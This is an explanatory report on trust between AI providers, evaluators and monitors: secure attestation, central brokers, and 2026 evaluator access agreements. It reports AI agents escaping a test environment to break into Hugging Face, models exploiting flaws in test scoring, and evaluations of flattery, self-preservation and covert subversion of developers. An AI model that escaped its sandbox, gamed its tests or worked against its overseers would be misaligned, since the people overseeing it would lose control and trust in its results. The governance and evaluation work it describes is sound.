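# Trust between AI providers, evaluators and monitors: central brokers and distributed designs

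## Who has to trust whom, and for what

Several companies build advanced AI models, separate organisations test those models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and others monitor the models once the public is using them. Each party holds information the others cannot see, so each has to accept some claims it cannot check alone. Making such claims believable is a problem in AI governance, but many of the solutions come from older fields: financial auditing, computer security, and the systems that let a student at one university log in to a service run by another. The solutions range from ordinary contracts to specially built computer chips.

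A provider develops an AI model or serves it to others. An evaluator tests a model, or a provider's safeguards, and reports the result. A monitor, which may be a person, a program or another AI model, watches AI systems in use and flags misuse or bad behaviour. A relying party, such as a regulator or a hospital choosing which model to buy, acts on a result it did not produce. One organisation can hold several of these roles. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic are both providers, and they have assessed each other's systems. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count these assessments among the promising recent developments.

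One case will serve as the example throughout. A provider has a model whose weights are secret. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can copy the model. An evaluator has a set of secret test questions. A regulator, who sees neither the weights nor the questions, must decide whether the model may stay on sale.

The first two parties in this example have close real counterparts. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) describe what they believe is the first test with real secrets on both sides. Google supplied a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The questions came from the unused reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, encrypted the questions and judged the answers. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*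 (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes an earlier trial that only rehearsed the procedure. Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used an old public model and a public set of biology questions, so neither side had secrets to protect.

### Why both sides keep secrets

The provider wants to keep its weights secret because those of a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars to produce, on a 2024 estimate, and anyone who steals them has the model. The evaluator wants to keep its questions secret from the provider because they may otherwise end up in the next model's training data, by design or by accident, and a high score would then reflect memorized answers. Trask and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues (2024), who found strong evidence of such leakage in roughly half of the 31 models they examined. Questions about weapons or hacking can also be dangerous in themselves.

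Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, put the conflict in set notation. P_M is the information the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_M is the information it requires from the evaluator. P_E and R_E are the same two sets for the evaluator. A privacy problem exists if P_M ∩ R_E is not empty, meaning that the evaluator requires something the owner wants to hide, or if P_E ∩ R_M is not empty. If neither intersection is empty, the problem is mutual.

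The second overlap arises even though a provider has no obvious need to read the test questions. The provider wants proof that the evaluator is staying within the agreed bounds and guarding its access properly, and the easiest way to get that proof is to watch what the evaluator does, which reveals the questions.

In ordinary practice, the evaluator has to trust the provider with its test questions. An evaluator usually reaches a proprietary model through an API, a connection that carries its questions to the provider's servers, where they arrive in plain text. The provider may promise to keep no logs, but the evaluator has to take its word for that. Bucknall and colleagues give this as the reason why OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on a "semi-private" set of puzzles from the ARC-AGI benchmark and not on the fully private set.

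They also compare the situation with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen's software used the steering wheel position, speed and other readings to detect when a car was undergoing the official test, and changed the engine's emissions accordingly. An AI provider would not need such sophisticated detection, because it usually knows which tests are taking place and the model never leaves its control.

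### What each party needs assured

For the regulator in the example to rely on the result, six things have to hold.

1. The evaluator tested the right model. Over an API it sees only the answers, and cannot tell which version produced them. A unique identifier for each version would help, and Bucknall and colleagues note that it need not reveal anything about how the model works.
2. The agreed test ran, and nothing else did. Trask and colleagues use the word "veracity" for this: whoever operates the computer could pretend to run the program requested, run a different one, and send back false results.
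3. Both secrets stayed secret. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for security devices attached to AI chips, sets the bar high: each side should learn the final result of the evaluation and nothing more.
4. The published result is an honest account of what happened. Every number in it can be genuine and the account still mislead. Trask and colleagues cite Singh and colleagues (2025), who showed that one leading lab tried 27 private variants of its model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and then published the top scorer.
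5. The model in use is the model that the evaluator tested. A provider could swap versions after the test, and even an honest one changes its systems constantly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks.
6. The service stays available. A test that one party can halt at will gives that party a veto over bad news, and a regulator who cannot reach the checking service must either wait or decide blind.

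The provider and the evaluator can each protect some of this themselves. The regulator is much less able to, because it depends on almost the whole list and has neither the weights to compare nor the questions to ask again. A monitor needs to trust less, but its warnings are only as reliable as the records it sees. Beers and Toner mention deleting a model's logs and swapping an audited model for an unaudited one as tricks that future technical set-ups could prevent.

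How much evidence a relying party needs depends on whether it fears mistakes or deception. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the lower levels, the auditor relies on what the company supplies, while at the highest level the auditor can rule out significant deception. In January 2026 they judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible, so auditors could not then give a regulator who suspected deception the assurance it needed.

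### From direct contracts to shared designs

When providers give outsiders deeper access, they mostly do it through individually negotiated, confidential contracts. This works for a handful of partners, but if each of 6 providers wants to work with each of 8 evaluators, they need 6 × 8 = 48 agreements. If they all deal through one intermediary, each signs once, and they need only 6 + 8 = 14. A seventh provider would add eight agreements under the first arrangement and one under the second. With only two providers and two evaluators, an intermediary doesn't reduce the number of agreements, since both arrangements take four.

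That calculation overstates the present burden because it assumes that everyone wants to work with everyone. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside testing is voluntary and concentrated among a few developers, and most evaluators get only the access that any customer has. A mature system would need the 48 contracts, but few people are drafting them today.

Universities faced the same problem about twenty years ago, when each campus had to agree with each online service on how to recognise a student. Slides from the University of Cambridge (2007) state that bilateral agreements do not scale. According to InCommon's *What Does the Federation Do?*, they become difficult at around ten partners. InCommon is a body formed in 2004 to address this problem in the United States. Each organisation sets up its processes once, when it joins (InCommon, 2017).

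A central broker is one intermediary through which many providers, evaluators or monitors deal with one another. The term covers two jobs. NIST's *Common Federation Requirements*, the US standards agency's rules for sharing logins between organisations, distinguishes them. A federation authority decides who may join and on what terms, so that members need not vet each other. A proxy, which some systems call a broker, passes every message between members. Either can reduce the number of contracts needed, but only the proxy has to handle the messages. In the example, a federation authority would keep a list of approved evaluators, while a proxy would hold the weights and the questions during the test.

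In a federated design, several authorities are each responsible for their own members and agree to recognise one another. If the 14 organisations were split between two such authorities, there would be 15 relationships, made up of 14 memberships and one agreement between the authorities. Universities use this design on a large scale through eduGAIN, which links national login federations. eduGAIN gives an undated count of more than 2,600 institutions that vouch for users and 1,800 services that accept them. If each institution instead signed a contract with each service, they would need about 4.7 million contracts.

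A distributed design is one in which no single party's failure or dishonesty is enough to falsify the outcome. For instance, the regulator might accept a result only when two of three independent brokers report it. A federation does not automatically meet this definition, since one careless authority can admit a bad evaluator whom all the others then recognise. Using several brokers helps protect the result from falsification, but it can also require more agreements and make the inputs less secret. If all 14 organisations must join all three brokers, the number of agreements rises back to 42, and if each broker handles the weights and the questions, they can leak from three places.

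Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI*, weigh similar options for managing the identities of AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf. They list a single point of failure, bottlenecks and abuse of power as drawbacks of the central option. Their objections to federation include complicated trust management and a tendency for security to fall to the level of the weakest member. They expect designs with no central operator to be hard to govern. They base these judgements on reasoning rather than measurement, and agent identity is a different problem from testing, but the trade-offs carry over fairly well.

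### Four ways an intermediary can fail

A dishonest broker can pass on a result it knows to be false, or exploit the information its position gives it. NIST notes that a login proxy can build a profile of the services each person uses, which neither side could do alone. A broker for AI tests could similarly learn the weaknesses of each provider's model.

An honest broker can still be broken into. An attacker who gets into a proxy doesn't need to attack the organisations on either side, because their information already flows through it. The broker's staff may keep believing that every result they send out is sound.

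An intermediary can also be captured, meaning that its judgement bends towards those it serves. Capture is slower and harder to prove than lying or a break-in. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the payments company Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors draw most of their revenue from a few large clients. They draw a related warning from the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where regulators had let the manufacturer certify too much of its own work. AI evaluators already depend on providers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. A broker paid by six providers would also depend on a few large clients for its revenue.

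The last possibility is an outage or error, such as the servers going down or someone attaching the right score to the wrong version of the model. The damage may be as great for the regulator as if someone had acted in bad faith.

These problems need different remedies. Encryption limits what an intruder can steal from a broker but does not prevent capture. Changing who pays the broker may restore its independence but will not keep its servers running.

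### Where the trust goes

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a reference document from the engineers who maintain the internet's protocols, distinguish trust from trustworthiness. Trust is a choice one party makes about another, and trustworthiness is a quality of the other party that may or may not justify that choice. A good design supplies better evidence of trustworthiness and changes whom people must decide whether to trust, but none of the designs removes that decision.

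With a direct contract, the evaluator trusts the provider's word and can sue if the provider breaks it. With a broker, both sides trust the broker. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary who sees the whole evaluation, which they say requires no new technology. They add that somebody would have to make sure the intermediary is trustworthy and unbiased, so the original problem of trust remains but now applies to the intermediary. In a federation, each member relies on the admission standards of authorities it did not choose. A distributed design depends on trust that the parties will not collude and do not share a hidden fault.

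Secure hardware moves the trust to whoever makes and runs the machine. Trask and colleagues' method assumes that the chip's manufacturer and the cloud company will not collude against the user, and they acknowledge that it is not a "trustless system". In their pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and operated the service that signed and verified the evidence about the software, so AVERI still had to place a good deal of trust in the company whose model it was testing.

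### Hashes, signatures, certificates and attestation

Four basic tools recur in almost every protocol for this problem.

A hash is a short, fixed-length string that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, even a tiny change gives a different one, and with a sound method nobody can in practice construct a second file that matches. The provider can give the regulator a hash of its secret weights without revealing the weights. If the hash of the weights in use later matches, they are identical to the original weights. The regulator can't tell from a match whether the model is safe, and someone reliable has to compute the second hash on the machine that serves customers.

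To sign a message digitally, the signer uses a private key, which it never shares. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check that the holder of the private key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. If the evaluator signs its findings, a broker cannot change the score undetected, but it can still suppress the findings. A valid signature also doesn't show that the findings are true.

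A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular person, organisation or device. Relying on it means also trusting the issuer's key. That key may have its own certificate from another issuer, and so on up the chain to a root of trust, a key or authority that the checker accepts without further proof. For secure chips, the root of trust is usually the manufacturer, which publishes certificates for the keys built into its chips. If the manufacturer mishandles its own keys, the certificates that depend on them can no longer be trusted.

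Attestation combines the other three. It is signed evidence of what a system is or what it ran. In the hardware version, the machine hashes each layer of software as it loads, and a key rooted in the chip signs the list of hashes. Birkholz and colleagues compare the procedure to using a passport. A citizen brings a birth certificate to the passport office, which checks it and issues a passport. The border guard then accepts the passport without seeing the birth certificate. In the running example, the testing machine is the citizen, the regulator is the border guard, and the passport office is whoever compares the signed hashes with the values expected for the agreed software. The checker first sends a random number, which the machine must include in what it signs, so that no one can present old evidence.

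All of this identifies the software but doesn't show whether it is secure. Trask and colleagues point out that if the approved software lets an administrator log in remotely, that person could change the code after the machine has sent its signed hash. The evaluator would then have a genuine attestation of a program that is no longer running.

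## Direct agreements between AI developers and evaluators

In 2026 most deeper access still came through individually negotiated contracts. Each contract settles what the evaluator may look at, whom it may interview, who pays, what the provider may remove from the report, and whether the evaluator needs permission to publish. A regulator who reads the report needs to know these terms, because a finding of no problems means little if the evaluator had four days and no right to publish bad news.

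### Early agreements

In early summer 2025, competitors Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to test each other's public models, and they released their findings in parallel that August. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's side in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. They ran Anthropic's in-house tests on OpenAI's models in simulated settings, with some external safeguards switched off. The tests looked for flattery of users, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, among other things. The exercise did not cover either company's unreleased models.

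OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm claims about a model's safety or add evidence for them. As described, the provider makes the claims and the evaluator checks them, so the provider has a large say in what gets examined.

Many of the best-documented agreements involve METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Its terms have varied considerably, even with the same provider. When it reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR (2025) obtained unpublished evidence, in writing and in conversation, and judged that Anthropic's cuts to the public version were justified on balance. In early 2026 it ran a pilot with several companies, none of which had the right to approve the industry-level report, according to METR's *Frontier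 Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

By September, METR (2026) was working under tighter terms on another job, with ten business days of API access to test Claude Opus 5.5, a new Anthropic model. METR drafted a summary for the system card, the document that accompanies a model's release. Anthropic could review and edit the draft, and METR signed off on the final text. Readers of the card can't tell which sentences Anthropic changed. METR (2026) had been more open when it updated its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, publishing both versions with an appendix on the differences.

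A provider can review an evaluator's report without distorting it. Lucas Sato, a METR employee, listed what was removed from an earlier METR report on an OpenAI model, including details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He wrote that none of the removals affected METR's conclusions or tone, though outsiders cannot verify this. He also wrote that such a review was reasonable for a document never intended as formal oversight.

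Short deadlines limit what an evaluator can find, whatever its publication rights. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test the Astra model before release. SecureBio cut back its plans and got only four days, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. A voluntary standard among evaluators states that they often need 20 business days or more. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power", and that only a legal duty to allow outside evaluation would change this.

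### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code. OpenAI brought in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from another non-profit. Mother Jones reports that they had two days on site at first and that OpenAI later invited them back twice, for six days in all. According to METR's report of late August, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. To read them all in those six days, each investigator would have had to read almost 4,000 a day.

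They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents instead, and acknowledged in the report that these have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, judged that this was not a complete study, which seems fair. A regulator who relies on the report has to trust that OpenAI handed over complete records and that the investigators caught their agents' mistakes. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work, according to CNBC (2026), but the investigators were still short of time.

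### Anthropic's agreement with METR

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR researchers roughly the same access as its own risk assessment staff. The researchers have company computers, office space and internal tools. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), which quotes the announcement, adds that Anthropic employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. The researchers cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

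METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what is missing. If Anthropic redacted an embarrassing finding by falsely calling it a trade secret, METR could say publicly that the redaction was unjustified.

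These terms followed a difficult negotiation. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that providers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of redactions and limits on access.

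The fear of leaks has some basis, because an evaluator with employee-level access is one more place from which a provider's secrets can escape. METR's *Updates* mentions two security incidents at METR in 2026. In one, attackers stole an API key for public models. METR believes that they reached no sensitive information.

Few evaluators get such terms. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators, and only METR is in the top one. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, does narrowly defined reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge in public. When Anthropic says an independent evaluator has examined one of its models, a regulator should ask which tier the evaluator was in.

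Anthropic compares the METR arrangement with banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the comparison weakens the company's case. He says large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of settled procedure, whereas six people at an AI company will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Krell does not raise another flaw in the comparison, which is that regulators send the bank examiners, whereas Anthropic picked METR itself. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, quoted in the same article, welcomed the agreement as exactly the oversight people had been asking for.

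### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September to match Anthropic's promise of evaluators with employee-level access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the announcements at length. Each assessor has a different job:

- Apollo Research will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
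- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model earns rewards for its output. It can sample saved versions of the model and the monitoring records, and it sets its own priorities within that run. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, has preliminary agreement.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
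- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings.

Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

Apollo's agreement is the closest counterpart to METR's at Anthropic.

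| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about models subverting their developers |
| Access | Roughly that of risk assessment staff | In the first stage, selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Off limits | Customer data, privileged information, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
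| Talking to staff | Employees may speak as they would to a colleague | OpenAI selects the employees |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Comment on redactions | METR may say whether they were justified | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |

Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI provides a formal attestation or Apollo can establish the finding independently. Attestation here means formal confirmation from the company, not the chip-based kind. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitor for a week during training. Apollo can publish this if OpenAI attests to it or if Apollo can confirm it from the monitor's records. If OpenAI declines and Apollo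 can't access the records, Apollo must leave the fact out, though it may tell readers that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how that limits its conclusions.

The rule keeps hearsay and honest mistakes out of the report. But it also lets OpenAI keep out a true statement by refusing the attestation and withholding the records that would make one unnecessary. Apollo's right to disclose a refusal is the main check on this, but it is weaker than it looks because readers would learn that something was missing, but not how serious it was.

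Critics objected mainly to how much OpenAI decides. Mother Jones points out that OpenAI often approves the individual members of the assessors' teams and chooses which employees they may speak to. Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would be "less expansive" than the assessment METR had proposed in October. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and considered the partners credible, but concluded that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge.

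OpenAI, however, describes the agreements as a first phase, with longer "embedded engagements" to follow, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It also says they support its commitments under the voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September, which includes working with an outside auditor or evaluator. The agreements may well satisfy the accord, which commits companies to much less than Altman had promised.

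The interview terms were already sensitive because of a dispute about staff. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for, in its words, "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, CNBC reports. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to embedding external assessors.

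The public evidence doesn't settle why OpenAI dismissed them. But for an evaluator, the effect of the dismissals on other employees matters as much as the reason. If Balesni is right about the mood inside the company, staff may hold back even in interviews that OpenAI has approved, and Apollo would have no easy way to tell whether they were holding back or had nothing to report.

### METR's report on Anthropic's pace

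On 5 November 2026, METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work was separate from the October arrangement and began before it. METR spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers ruled out faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) as the cause, and guessed that much of the change came from using AI to improve AI.

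The estimate is loose, and Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives its range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team had some disagreements of its own, and METR warned that the speed-up might be limited to well-specified tasks.

Readers can do little to narrow that range themselves. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. The agreement for this project let Anthropic redact any non-public information, a much wider power than it has under the October terms, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely and could disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*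 (2026) includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR wrote that the public must rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal.

For example, METR saw no convincing evidence that shortages of computing power or data, or a slowdown in algorithmic progress, would hold Anthropic back within the next 12 months. If true, this is among the most important findings in the report, because it would mean that the acceleration could continue. METR added that its view had changed during the assessment and that it might be missing some bottlenecks. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so an outside economist who suspects that METR misjudged the supply of chips cannot check or correct it.

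Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, though he accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would also show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risk that worries METR. He called it a trade-off and said the company was still assessing the pros and cons. His argument is plausible, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would make the same one. Only people who have read the redacted passages can tell how much was removed for safety and how much for commercial advantage.

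Anthropic's redaction rights didn't prevent METR from criticizing the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also found that Anthropic's public August risk report understated the acceleration. McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

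The access also affected the answer. Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at public models could argue that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress had not changed, and that the figures for unreleased models rule this out. Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's evidence from public models alone. Other evaluators can run their own tests on those models without special access, but they cannot learn from the results how far ahead the internal models are, which was the question that mattered here.

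### Who pays the evaluator

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by taking no compensation for its risk assessments. It acknowledges, however, that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units used to meter model use. In one report, METR told readers that free use and its work with unreleased models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies", according to NPR. It also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff and that some people on the project behind the report had close personal relationships with such staff.

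In August METR announced donors' commitments of around $71 million over six months, so it can probably survive without any one provider's goodwill. But a provider can decline to renew METR's access, so METR would still need that goodwill to do its work. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the issue goes beyond payment to whether an unfavourable report has consequences for the auditor's business.

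Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is more exposed to conflicts of interest. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and the two companies have a separate business relationship in which Accenture promotes Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. NPR reported that neither company addressed the potential conflict in its press release. In defense of direct payment, Anthropic said that the work was important and urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

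Some evaluators fund their own tests of models already on the market. The startup Gray Swan pays for its own public assessments and keeps editorial control, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. In results reported on 1 December, it measured how often models exploited flaws in a test's scoring instead of doing the task. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan also developed a separate set of safety tests with Nvidia, whose models it ranks, although Nvidia's models did badly.

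### Comparing reports made on different terms

Limits on access and limits on publication damage a report in different ways. Suppose 20 of 100 models have a serious flaw and the evaluator never raises a false alarm. With good access, it detects the flaw in 15 of the 20, and with narrow access in only 5. The table shows what a regulator would see in each case.

| Terms | Warnings published | Clean reports published | Flawed models among the clean reports |
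|---|---|---|---|
| Good access, free to publish | 15 | 85 | 5 (6%) |
| Narrow access, free to publish | 5 | 95 | 15 (16%) |
| Good access, provider can block a report | 0 | 85 | 5 (6%) |
| Good access, provider can rewrite findings | 0 | 100 | 20 (20%) |

When an evaluator has limited access, as Apollo does at OpenAI, a report of no problems is much weaker evidence, because the evaluator may have missed problems it could not look for. The limited access is no reason to doubt a serious problem that the evaluator does report.

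If a provider can block reports and blocks every bad one, the clean reports remain as reliable as before. The regulator can infer a bad result from a missing report only if it knows that the evaluator tested the model, so even a public list of evaluations in progress would help. A power to rewrite findings is the worst of the three. If the provider uses it fully, every report is clean, and a model with a clean report still has a 20% chance of being flawed, the same as before the evaluation. Real providers wouldn't go that far every time, and evaluators can refuse to sign, as METR could have done with the Opus 5.5 summary. But a reader who knows only that a provider could edit the text has to allow for the possibility that it did.

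The table doesn't cover redaction of the kind in METR's November report. The regulator sees METR's conclusion but not the evidence for it, so it has to decide how good METR's judgement is.

Comparing two providers is harder than judging one. METR's finding that Anthropic has sped up rests on internal data, including scores for unreleased models. If nobody has looked at OpenAI's data in the same way, the lack of a similar finding doesn't mean OpenAI is moving more slowly. A provider that shares its records may look worse than one that doesn't, which may discourage other providers from sharing theirs. Common minimum terms would reduce the problem, but each provider now negotiates its own.

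Such reports could also help a rival provider judge how fast a competitor is moving. In his September essay Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow the pace at which it improves its models. A company that is willing to slow down if others do would want proof that they have. METR's report gives an estimate of Anthropic's speed, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence so that rivals could not use it, and a rival therefore has to trust an evaluator that Anthropic chose. The rival may find this easier if METR also works inside its own offices, as METR is due to do at OpenAI, although the assessment there concerns misbehaviour in one training run, not the speed of research.

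The newer contracts have so far given outsiders little to judge. By early December 2026, neither METR's embedded team at Anthropic nor any of OpenAI's four assessors appeared to have published a report under the autumn terms. At that point Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, still described OpenAI's plan as "at least some form of embedded evaluators". Apollo's four-month period, if it began at signing, ends in mid-March 2027.

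## Central brokers and how they fail

When each provider negotiates its own terms, a regulator comparing two evaluators' reports must first compare their contracts. A central broker could take over some of that work by accrediting evaluators, running tests for many providers, or passing the results to others. Unlike an accreditor, a shared tester may work on several competitors' unreleased models at once. A broker that passes on results has to deliver all of them, including the scores that providers would rather hide.

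### Who counts as a qualified evaluator

California took on the role of accreditor through two laws that received final approval on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets the state recognise AI auditors with expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems as independent verification organizations (IVOs). Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 January 2028. Applicants must describe their qualifications and their proposed benchmarks and methods. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its status, which must consider factors including false statements, conflicts of interest and cybersecurity lapses.

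AB 1405 adds a public registry of AI auditors, due by 1 January 2029. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit from that date. SB 813 defines a covered audit as an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The public will be able to report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency can remove auditors who break the rules and refer them to the Attorney General.

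SB 813 expressly leaves companies free to develop and deploy AI without hiring an IVO. A Californian regulator in the running example could eventually check whether the evaluator was registered, but it couldn't use SB 813 to make the provider hand over the model.

An early version of SB 813 would have given developers a reason to seek certification voluntarily. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces summaries of the successive drafts, shows that courts would have presumed the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Legislators dropped this presumption. A court may now treat an audit as relevant evidence but not as conclusive. Developers therefore have less reason to seek an audit, but also less reason to look for a lenient auditor.

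Both laws tolerate some conflicts of interest. An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. AB 1405 forbids auditors from seeking or negotiating a job with a client during the audit. An earlier version would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, and from auditing any company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The enacted version has a general ban on interests and relationships that would reasonably cast doubt on an auditor's independence. The effect of that ban will depend largely on how strictly the agency interprets it.

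At the end of 2026 there was no registry to consult or IVO to hire. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office says in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that SB 813 takes effect on 1 January, but the agency's work only starts then. The registry will also need funding. The agency estimated that a 2025 version of it would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to require embedded evaluators at the most advanced AI companies.

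Evaluators have begun to write their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum is an industry group whose launch event featured speakers from METR, SecureBio, AVERI and other organisations. It publishes AEF-1, the standard that recommends 20 business days for many evaluations. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation and includes a checklist about working conditions and conflicts of interest, which evaluators fill in themselves. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, cites early use of AEF-1 by Transluce, METR and SecureBio. The signatories also ask for protection from retaliation and for the same access as a company's own senior risk staff, and they acknowledge that far more work is necessary.

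The checklist covers whether evaluation staff currently work for the provider, but not whether they left last month or hope to join next month, as Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. By comparison, the journal PNAS counts interests from the previous 48 months. In METR's November report on Anthropic's pace, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the answer to the question about simultaneous employment was still "No". Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for the job talks, which readers could learn of only because METR revealed more than that question required. California's ban on job talks would have covered the case if the law had been in force and the work had counted as a covered audit.

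AEF-1 also bars the provider under test from controlling the evaluator, but does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could continue the assessment. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Gaps like these do more damage in a shared standard than in a single contract because they affect every evaluator that adopts the standard.

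### Testing once and sharing the result

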